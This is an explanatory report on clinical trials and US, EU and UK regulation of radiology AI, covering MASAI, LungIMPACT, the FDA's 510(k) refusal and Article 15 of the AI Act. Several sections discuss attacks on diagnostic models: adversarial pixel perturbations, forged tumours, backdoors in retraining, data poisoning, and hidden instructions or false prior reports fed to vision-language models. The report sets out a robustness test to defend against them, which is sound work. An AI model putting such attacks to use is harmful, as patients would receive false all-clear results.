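In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Two readings find more cancers than one, but they take a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which the PACS randomly assigned each new mammogram to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score.

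| Risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Radiologists | AI marks on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Yes |

The software also labelled the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. Radiologists read each image before turning on the AI's marks, which should have limited automation bias, but they could see the risk score from the start. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, which then received standard double reading.

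The full results cover women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. The PACS randomly assigned 105,934 of them. The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

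| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. The workload reduction was measured in readings, not hours, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

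An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. The trial's main outcome was the rate of these cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help. Some of the extra cancers would never have made the woman ill, and treating them only harms her.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, so AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse on this measure. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a 12% reduction. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that AI-supported reading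 is better.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be tumours that the next screening round would have found, in which case finding them earlier could save lives, but some may be harmless. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since most of the extra invasive tumours were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Two years of follow-up is too short to show an effect on deaths.

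The MASAI results also come from a single version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms and reports that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. This apparent improvement also changes which women get a second reader, and MASAI didn't test the effect of that change. The trial used one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and nearly all its radiologists had years of experience.

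A larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. Neither trial can therefore show that it is safe for software to clear mammograms without a radiologist, as Vara's product does.

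### LungIMPACT: faster reports, no faster diagnosis

The English trial, LungIMPACT, tested AI triage of chest X-rays. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyses 93,326 X-rays of adults whose GPs had referred them to five NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. AI software called qXR analysed every X-ray as soon as the radiographer had taken it, and staff could see its marks when they reported the X-ray. On randomly chosen days, qXR also sent an alert to the worklist when it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray first. On other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. The trial therefore measured the effect of changing the reporting order, not the overall effect of using AI.

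| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, counting only those within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only reporting time differed by a statistically significant amount. Stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly among the 558 people with lung cancer. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from about 17% faster to 16% slower, so a small benefit remains possible.

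The simplest explanation is that prioritisation saved 13 hours in a process that took about 46 days. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a press release from his hospital trust, UCLH (2026), that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". After the report, staff still have to contact the patient, find a CT appointment and a clinic slot, and discuss the case at a meeting of specialists. Under national guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. Only 477 CT scans in the trial met this limit, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

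Members of the same team had earlier tested a bigger change, in which radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient straight to CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. When a report arrives 34 hours later, the patient has gone home and needs a new appointment. The AI trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), had noted that patients might wait while staff checked the AI's result, but the whole trial had only 172 same-day CT scans.

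LungIMPACT also shows the danger of relying on interim results. In 2024, AuntMinnie covered them under the headline "Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing." The final analysis showed no such benefit.

The AI and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended action in 4,994, or 19%. The paper's abstract gives 6,750 instead, apparently because it includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

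In 53 of the people with cancer, the AI classified the X-ray as abnormal but the person reporting it judged it normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found it abnormal. The AI may have flagged something other than the tumour, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite reporting errors, but a radiologist who distrusts the software can also delay a diagnosis.

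### England's £21 million programme

In 2023, before these results were available, NHS England announced £21 million for chest-imaging AI in 66 trusts, grouped into regional networks. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) studied ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents. Eight planned to use the AI for prioritisation, which the LungIMPACT researchers later advised against for GP-referred chest X-rays.

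NHS England expected the software to be in use by December 2023. The first trusts started using it in April 2024, and 24 of the 66 were using it by that November. By June 2025, 43 were using it, according to Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Choosing a supplier took longer than planned, partly because losing companies disputed the decisions, sometimes with legal challenges. Some members of the selection panels also doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart.

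Each trust then had to connect the AI to its PACS and radiology records, and get local safety and data-protection approvals. Staff ran selected scans through the system to check that images and results reached the right place. Some trusts also used a "shadow mode", in which the AI processed scans but nobody used its output for patients. One network found the work easier because all its trusts had the same PACS.

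The evaluators expected trusts to adjust the threshold for an abnormal result early on, to control demand for follow-up scans. Two hospitals using the same product at different thresholds could therefore miss different numbers of cancers, and a trial run at one threshold is weaker evidence of how the product performs at another.

Most of the staff interviewed had not yet used the AI with patients. They hoped for quicker reports and an extra safety net, but worried that it would miss disease and wondered who would be accountable. The few who had used it found it easy. Staff were trained to make their own assessment before looking at the AI's, which is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but some trainees wanted more practice on real cases.

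NHS England asked trusts for figures from before deployment and from 3, 6 and 12 months after it. Eight of 11 networks had submitted their first set when Ramsay and colleagues examined the data. Radiology systems already record the number of scans and the time to report them, but measuring the stage of cancers at diagnosis requires linking radiology records to cancer registrations, which not every trust could do. Disagreements between the AI and the radiologist were also hard to record in daily use. Data on these disagreements would be more useful for assessing safety than reporting times, which could improve even while the AI was missing cancers.

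Before-and-after figures also can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes. Some networks reorganised their reporting at the same time, and backlogs had started to fall before the AI arrived. Woznitza and colleagues describe a similar problem at a single trust, where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after the trust introduced AI, but the trust had also extensively redesigned its service.

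### Levels of evidence

A product that does well in one kind of study can fail in the next. Woznitza and colleagues cite a study of 2,568 stored chest X-rays in which AI raised radiologists' AUC from 0.71 to 0.81 and scored 0.96 on its own. Results like these made prioritisation look promising, but studies of stored X-rays couldn't test whether a hospital would have a CT slot free.

| Type of study | What it can support | What it leaves open |
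|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | The model can separate diseased from healthy images in a stored collection | Whether it relies on a shortcut specific to that collection |
| External test | Accuracy holds at hospitals that supplied no training data | Shortcuts common to all the hospitals, and how radiologists will respond |
| Reader study | The AI changes radiologists' decisions under test conditions | Daily work, where disease is rarer and time is short |
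| Prospective trial | The AI changes detection, workload or waiting times in a working service | Whether patients live longer or better |
| Patient-outcome study | Patients do better with the AI | Other versions, thresholds and health systems |

MASAI is a prospective trial whose main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, is close to a direct measure of patient health, because these cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the evidence of benefit from AI that flags findings is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy.

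Few products have evidence this good. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 products on sale in Europe. A follow-up with the same main title, by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), covers 173 products. It groups studies in a similar way, from technical and diagnostic accuracy, through clinical decisions and patient outcomes, to costs and effects on society. Lunde's American count, mentioned earlier, linked only three cleared devices to studies of patient outcomes.

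### What a good trial says about a manipulated scan

Trials sample ordinary patients and unaltered images, so they estimate the software's average performance. Because attackers don't pick scans at random, even a very large trial provides little evidence about how the software performs on a scan that someone has altered to make it fail.

If someone had hidden 30 of the 338 cancers in MASAI's AI group, the detection rate would have dropped from 6.4 to 5.8 per 1,000 women screened, which is within the original confidence interval (5.7 to 7.1). AI-supported screening would still have looked better than standard reading, which detected 5.0 per 1,000, even though 30 women would have wrongly received a clear result.

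Some of those women would later have been diagnosed with interval cancers, but this might not have exposed the attack. Lång and colleagues report that 20–30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious when radiologists review the earlier mammogram. An adversarial perturbation would leave the tumour visible to those radiologists. If a forger had erased the tumour, the earlier mammogram would look normal, and the radiologists would probably conclude that the cancer had grown since.

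The trials do help estimate the harm from a successful attack. In MASAI, lowering a score from 10 to 7 would remove the second radiologist and the AI's marks. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, about 9% of the cancers found in MASAI's comparison group. Losing the second reader would therefore usually matter less than the effect of a false low score on the first reader. MASAI didn't measure that effect, but the experiments on automation bias suggest it could be large.

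For GP-referred patients in the LungIMPACT trial, an attacker who suppressed an AI alert would probably delay the report by hours but barely delay the cancer diagnosis. A delay of hours does matter in emergencies such as a collapsed lung. This estimate also doesn't account for radiologists looking less carefully when they see no AI marks on the image.

In the MASAI trial, the software failed to process mammograms in 342 cases, which were safely handled by double reading. A manipulated mammogram would still receive a score, and because that score would look normal, the mammogram would not be sent to double reading.

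### Adding a robustness test

A robustness test would use stored scans, because forging the scans of patients awaiting treatment would be unethical. The scans would have confirmed diagnoses and come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Testers would alter copies of the scans and compare the software's answers before and after. The alterations should follow from a threat model and include ordinary faults such as missing slices, wrong header text and lossy compression. For a classifier, testers would add pixel changes, computed both with the model's own weights and on a substitute model. For a vision-language model, they would add hidden instructions and false earlier reports.

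The main result should be the share of diseased patients whom the software flags under every alteration:

S = (1/n) Σ minₐ f(a(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the scan of diseased patient i, n is the number of such patients, and a is one of the chosen alterations, including no change. The function f is 1 if the software flags the scan and 0 if it doesn't. A patient counts as missed if the software fails to flag the scan under any one of the alterations. Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 cancers on the original scans, and each of three alterations makes it miss a different ten of those 90. Sensitivity is then 80% under each alteration, and so is the average across the three, but the software flags only 60% of patients under all three.

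The test should measure specificity in the same way, because software that flagged everything would score 100% on sensitivity. It should also include radiologists, who would read some of the altered scans, viewing the scan and the AI's output in the same order as they do at work. This would show how often they catch the software's errors. A separate test for forged tumours should check whether a signature check, a forgery detector or a comparison with earlier scans exposes the altered file.

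Even this test can't establish the worst case, because an attacker may use an alteration that nobody tried. The result is still useful for comparing products and deciding which ones need a radiologist to read every scan.

Existing guidelines cover parts of such a test. CLAIM, a checklist for research papers on AI in medical imaging, includes a description of any robustness or sensitivity analysis. DECIDE-AI, which covers early trials with real patients, includes reporting of errors, malfunctions and harm. FUTURE-AI, a set of recommendations for trustworthy medical AI, makes robustness one of its six principles, emphasizing real-world variation such as differences between scanners. None of the three specifies a standard attack or a passing score. A research team that reported honestly could follow CLAIM or DECIDE-AI fully even if a single altered pixel pattern would defeat the product it studied.

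## Clearance in the United States: the 2026 refusal to exempt radiology AI from review

Companies can sell radiology AI in the United States without a trial like MASAI, and most products need only a 510(k) clearance. In October 2025, the Sydney-founded company Harrison.ai asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to drop that requirement for firms that already had clearance for one similar product. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. The dispute shows that little of the agency's review before sale concerns altered scans.

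### What a 510(k) review covers

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. As the notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025) explains, class I devices need only general controls, the basic rules that apply to every device. Class II devices also need special controls, requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer. Most AI devices are in class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A low- or moderate-risk device with nothing comparable on the market can take a separate route called de novo.

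For a 510(k), the manufacturer picks a product already on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that its device is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and test results must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence required depends on the type of software.

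| Type | Regulation (21 CFR) | What the software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe | 892.2070 | Marks possible findings | Radiologists read more accurately with it |
| CADx | 892.2060 | Characterises a lesion that may be cancer | Radiologists diagnose more accurately with it |
| CADe/x | 892.2090 | Marks and characterises findings | Radiologists do both more accurately with it |
| CADt | 892.2080 | Alerts staff to urgent scans | The software's own accuracy, and faster review of urgent scans |

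Evidence of how the software affects radiologists' readings usually comes from a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists read the same stored scans with and without the software. The manufacturer designs and runs the tests, and FDA reviewers assess the results. If the reviewers find a gap, they put the submission on hold until the manufacturer fills it.

The triage regulation also bars a CADt product from removing a scan from the reading queue, so software that clears normal mammograms without a radiologist, as Vara's does in Europe, wouldn't fit that category.

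### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered all four types, which made up about 15% of the FDA's AI clearances according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. A firm with one cleared CADt product could have sold other CADt products without a new 510(k). A firm with a cleared product of any of the other three types could have sold products of all three without a new 510(k). For example, a company that had cleared software for marking lung nodules could have started selling software that estimates whether a breast lump is cancer.

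Harrison.ai offered several safeguards in return, which the American College of Radiology (2026) listed in its comments to the FDA. Manufacturers would have to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, and include instructions in the software. They could sell only to sites that trained their staff, and the main users would have to be able to read scans without the AI. The existing special controls, inspections and recall rules would stay. Manufacturers would still have to test their products, but the FDA would no longer review the results before the software was used on patients' scans.

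Harrison.ai argued that slow review also harms patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition argued that manufacturers often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance only for narrow tasks. For example, Harrison.ai promotes systems that check for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine US clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT. However, checking for more findings doesn't necessarily help patients. In the LungIMPACT trial, AI triage sped up reports but not the diagnosis of lung cancer.

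The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the filing date as 22 October 2025, so the deadline would have fallen in late April. The FDA published the petition on 29 December and took comments until 27 February.

### Objections from radiologists

Harrison.ai counted 48 comments on the proposed exemption. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most opposed it. Innolitics (2026), a consultancy, sorted 20 of the comments in March and found a more even split, with six in favour, six against and eight in favour with conditions. The other comments may have been more hostile, or Carey may have counted conditional support as opposition.

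The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) firmly opposed the exemption. In its comments, RSNA (2026) pointed out that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or putting an urgent scan in the wrong place, whereas a conventional device would visibly break down. It also argued that one product's good performance is weak evidence that the next will perform well. Mammography and lung nodule models are trained on different patients and very different images, and a model can perform worse simply because it is used at another hospital. RSNA considered monitoring after sale too underdeveloped to replace review before sale.

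The American College of Radiology neither backed nor opposed the petition. It reported its members' worries and set out ten conditions in case the FDA granted it. Members feared that a company might get a simple product cleared only to qualify for an exemption for a harder one. The College therefore wanted the earlier clearance to match the new product in device type, kind of scan and technology. In its view, clearance of software for two-dimensional chest X-rays shouldn't exempt software for three-dimensional CT, and clearance of a narrow convolutional network shouldn't exempt a general foundation model unless the foundation model did a similar narrow task.

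Its members also objected to the cost. Hospitals would have to do more of the checking themselves, and US payers offer no dedicated payment for it. A large teaching hospital might manage, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Practices would also lose the public 510(k) summaries, which are prospective buyers' main source of information about how a product was tested. The College suggested replacing the summaries with public "model cards" and requiring manufacturers and hospitals to take part in a national registry. It runs services of both kinds and named them as examples, so it had some stake in the outcome, but the exemption would still have left a gap in public information.

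### Why the FDA refused

Under the law, the FDA may exempt a class II device only if a 510(k) isn't necessary to assure that the device is safe and effective. It generally considers four factors:

- The device has no significant history of misleading claims or of risks that come with its design.
- The characteristics it needs to work safely are well established.
- Users would readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change wouldn't materially raise the risk.
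- Changes are unlikely to move the device into another class.

In its 16-page letter, the FDA concluded that review was still necessary. Its concerns included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). That presumably follows from the first conclusion, since the law does not allow the FDA to exempt a device that still needs review.

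In the letter, the FDA mainly rejected the idea that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product. As Carey reports, the FDA replied that substantial equivalence is a finding about one device compared with one predicate. It doesn't certify how the company works, which might change by the next product. A new use needs its own clinical expertise, representative scans and method of establishing the right answer. Detection and diagnosis are also different tasks. A CADe product has to find a lesion, while the CADx product in the FDA's example scores one the user has already picked out.

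To support this, the agency reported from its own files that every product it cleared under one CAD product code over several years had first been put on hold. The reasons in each case included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of these companies already had a cleared CAD product. This is good evidence against the petition's central assumption, but weaker evidence that the FDA's demands were reasonable, because a hold that every successful applicant received can't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

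The FDA also objected to letting each manufacturer judge its product's risks and design a monitoring plan to match. The petition included no way for the agency to assess those plans.

The part of the refusal most relevant to manipulated scans concerns the third factor. The petition claimed that radiologists would easily detect harmful software changes by looking at the images. The FDA answered that, for an individual patient, it may be unclear whether the radiologist, the software and the true diagnosis agree until a misdiagnosis has already done harm. Radiologists often can't tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy.

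Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment supports the agency's position, since even very experienced radiologists usually chose the wrong category when the supposed AI advice was wrong. The petition's claim is even weaker for a forged tumour, because the radiologist would see the tumour on the image and the software would also mark it.

### Harrison.ai's reply

Harrison.ai accepted the decision but not the reasoning. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it wrote that the petition had put the gap between the United States and other countries "on the public record". It drew the opposite conclusion from the figure about holds, arguing that if even experienced companies all fall short, the FDA should reconsider the standard. The company also restated the figure loosely, applying it to every submission filed and not just those cleared. It wrote that the holds concerned performance testing "in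 most cases", whereas by Carey's account they all did.

The figure alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. The FDA eventually cleared all the products it covers, and it would help to know whether the missing tests had uncovered real faults before clearance. Harrison.ai usefully suggested looking at the findings companies remove from a product to get it cleared. The FDA records withdrawn submissions but doesn't systematically track these removals. Records of them could show whether review was mostly removing unreliable features or useful ones.

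Its other proposals, taken from the public comments, would have the FDA accept more data from hospitals abroad, count time saved as a clinical benefit, and rely mainly on standalone tests of the software instead of multi-reader studies. Reader studies are slow and expensive, and Harrison.ai argued that they add little because doctors routinely verify the AI's output. The American College of Radiology was open to a similar change for exempted products, provided that only people qualified to read scans unaided would use them.

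Standalone tests would make it much cheaper to test many findings, but they can't measure how radiologists react to a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' study of brain aneurysms, the software's false alarms led the least experienced radiologists to recommend many more follow-up scans. A standalone test would have counted the false alarms but missed their effect on the radiologists. An attacker who wants a radiologist to accept a false all-clear also relies on the radiologist being swayed by the software's error, so dropping reader studies would remove one of the few parts of a clearance that are relevant to manipulated scans.

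### Planning changes in advance

The FDA pointed Harrison.ai to an existing alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A cleared model normally stays fixed, and a significant change to it can require a new 510(k). With a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews them with the product. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose a company expects hospitals to buy a new model of X-ray machine. It could plan to retrain its pneumothorax detector on images from that machine and release the update only if sensitivity on a separate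 test set stayed above 90%. If the update passed, the company would not need a new 510(k).

Harrison.ai replied that this doesn't solve its problem, because it would still need the same evidence to bring a product that detects many findings to market. That seems fair, since a plan suits a company improving a detector the FDA has already cleared, and the petition was about selling new ones. RSNA likes the plans more and wants the FDA to require them, along with a way for hospitals to report problems directly, because a manufacturer can't see how its product interacts with other companies' AI in the same department.

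Retraining also gives an attacker another chance to plant a backdoor, which the tests in the plan would probably miss. That risk would be lower if the plan listed the sources of new training data and required a search for triggers before each release.

### Whether reviewers test for manipulated scans

None of the special controls for the four types requires evidence of how the software performs on a scan that someone has altered. And if nobody tested the predicate against adversarial perturbations, a new product could be just as easy to fool and still count as equivalent to it.

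Any duty manufacturers have to consider attackers comes mostly from cybersecurity law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Many AI products fit this definition. The manufacturer must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Its submission must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and a list of the product's software components. The list would help a hospital check whether its AI server runs a library with a newly discovered flaw.

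In its current guidance on these submissions, issued in February 2026, the FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model and security testing. The testing includes penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into the product, and fuzzing, in which software feeds the product malformed data to see whether it crashes. These tests are suited to finding ordinary software flaws. But an X-ray with an adversarial perturbation or a CT scan with a forged nodule is still a valid DICOM file, so the product processes it without an error message. A product could therefore pass both kinds of test and still miss the disease on every perturbed scan.

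The threat model is a better place to address manipulated images. A manufacturer that took it seriously would ask what happens if someone changes an image between the PACS and the AI server, and would then encrypt the connection or check for a signature. But the hospital controls much of that route. A supplier can offer encryption that the hospital never turns on, and the hospital in Mirsky and colleagues' test had not turned it on.

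The FDA went further in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and model evasion, a term that covers adversarial perturbations, as examples of threats. The FDA asks companies to explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model, but it doesn't specify an attack method, a size of pixel change or a score that a product must reach. A company could therefore respond by running projected gradient descent with full access to the model's weights, or by describing its encryption.

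That document was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after it came out. In the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the final version was on the B-list, for work the agency does if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has since moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that staff were working through comments on the draft, which also covers training data and models that become less accurate over time.

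FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final. A reviewer can already ask about adversarial attacks under section 524B, and a company can volunteer test results. But no rule requires every manufacturer to report how often its software misses disease on altered scans, so clearance isn't evidence that anyone has measured this. To make that reporting mandatory for every manufacturer, the FDA would probably have to write it into the special controls.

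### Foundation models and report-drafting software

The FDA classifies software by its intended use, so a product built on a foundation model can go through the ordinary 510(k) process if its output is narrow enough. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, cleared in September 2026, uses a model that learned general patterns from large numbers of X-rays, but it marks only four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and problems in the space around the lungs. Reviewers could therefore assess it like any other CADe product. Imaging Technology News reports that the same model already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe.

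Vision-language models that write reports are a form of generative AI, and as of autumn 2026 no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. Aidoc and Harrison.ai hold breakthrough designations for report drafting, but Harrison.ai's product remains for investigational use only. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company's announcement, says 16% of breakthrough devices have ever reached the market, although two of Harrison.ai's own four have been cleared.

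In a pilot study, Harrison.ai's drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, they included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The announcement gives no figure for the errors that the drafts introduced. Besides the images, the software reads the patient's history and earlier reports. This text is useful, but in Lee and colleagues' test a false earlier report cut GPT-5.5's accuracy roughly in half. A submission for such a product ought to show what happens when the text is wrong, a problem that doesn't arise for conventional CADe products because they process only images.

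In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stressed was not even draft guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. According to the law firm Katten, the paper proposes basing requirements on how much a device's output matters clinically and how independently the device acts. Under this approach, software that drafts a report for a radiologist to sign would face lighter requirements than software that files the same report alone. This fits the evidence that altered scans are much more dangerous when no person looks at the image.

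The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of physicians, with bench tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. No medical exam checks whether a candidate will follow instructions hidden in the margin of an X-ray, so an assessment based on physician training would miss such attacks unless testers added them deliberately.

Another idea is for the developer of a foundation model to give the FDA a confidential master file about it, which companies building on the model could draw on in their own submissions. Filing it wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its own device is safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). But one file could help reviewers trace a poisoned dataset or a weakness to prompt injection through every product built on the same model.

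It is less clear who is responsible for a model that a hospital adapts itself. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the US radiology company Radiology Partners, has asked the FDA to settle this, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*. Mosaic argues that a vision-language model designed and marketed for reading scans is a medical device even if the buyer trains it further before use. If the FDA disagreed, a developer could sell such a model as an unfinished component, and a hospital could use it on patients without anyone submitting test results to the agency.

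The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA lists draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Until that guidance appears, companies developing report-drafting software have to work out with the agency which tests will be enough for each product.

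## The EU AI Act's robustness duty and the law in Europe and the United Kingdom

The FDA can ask how radiology software performs on altered scans, but no US rule requires every manufacturer to test this. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, comes much closer to such a rule. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial perturbations. This duty doesn't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, and the EU may exempt them before then.

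### The wording of Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

To meet the robustness requirement, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. For radiology software, these would include missing CT slices, a wrong header field or an unfamiliar scanner. One accepted method is a fail-safe plan, such as the MASAI trial's double reading of mammograms the software couldn't process. Systems that keep learning after sale also need protection against feedback loops. A loop could arise if a developer retrained a report-drafting tool on reports that radiologists had signed after reading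 its drafts.

The cybersecurity rules require the system to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its output. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against four kinds of attack. Data poisoning corrupts the training set, for example with backdoor images. Model poisoning corrupts a pre-trained component, such as a public network that a company downloads and adapts. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, a definition that covers prompt injection as well as pixel changes. Confidentiality attacks extract confidential information, such as details of patients in the training data.

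*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes adversarial from natural causes of changed outputs, and notes that both can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. Article 15 divides robustness from cybersecurity along similar lines. A manufacturer needs different tests for robustness problems, such as a model mistaking one hospital's lettering for disease, and cybersecurity problems, such as a model responding to a white square that someone planted in the training images.

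The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether the duty covers some manipulated scans. A thief with a stolen password is plainly an unauthorised third party, but a clinic that alters its own patient's scan to justify an operation is entitled to submit scans. A manufacturer might argue that it need not guard against such a clinic. That argument could fail, because the passage on adversarial examples doesn't specify who made them.

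Article 15 probably offers even less protection against forged anatomy, because software that flags a convincing forged tumour is analysing the image correctly. The forger has exploited a weakness in the hospital's network, not in the AI.

### How X-ray software becomes high-risk

The AI Act relies on existing product law to decide which devices are high-risk. Radiology software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organisation to assess it before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so it also applies to American and Australian manufacturers that sell there.

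The EU's device law, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), took effect in May 2021 and sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa at least. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can kill, so a strict reading might put software that detects it in class III, though most radiology AI is in IIa or IIb. Classes IIa, IIb and III all require outside assessment, so nearly all diagnostic radiology software will be high-risk under the AI Act.

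The outside assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government and paid by the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 for the MDR. A notified body audits the company's quality system, including how it designs software, manages risks and follows up complaints. It also examines the technical file, which holds the test results and clinical evidence. For classes IIa and IIb, it may examine the files of representative products only. A company with several similar class IIa products could therefore be selling some whose files no assessor has examined.

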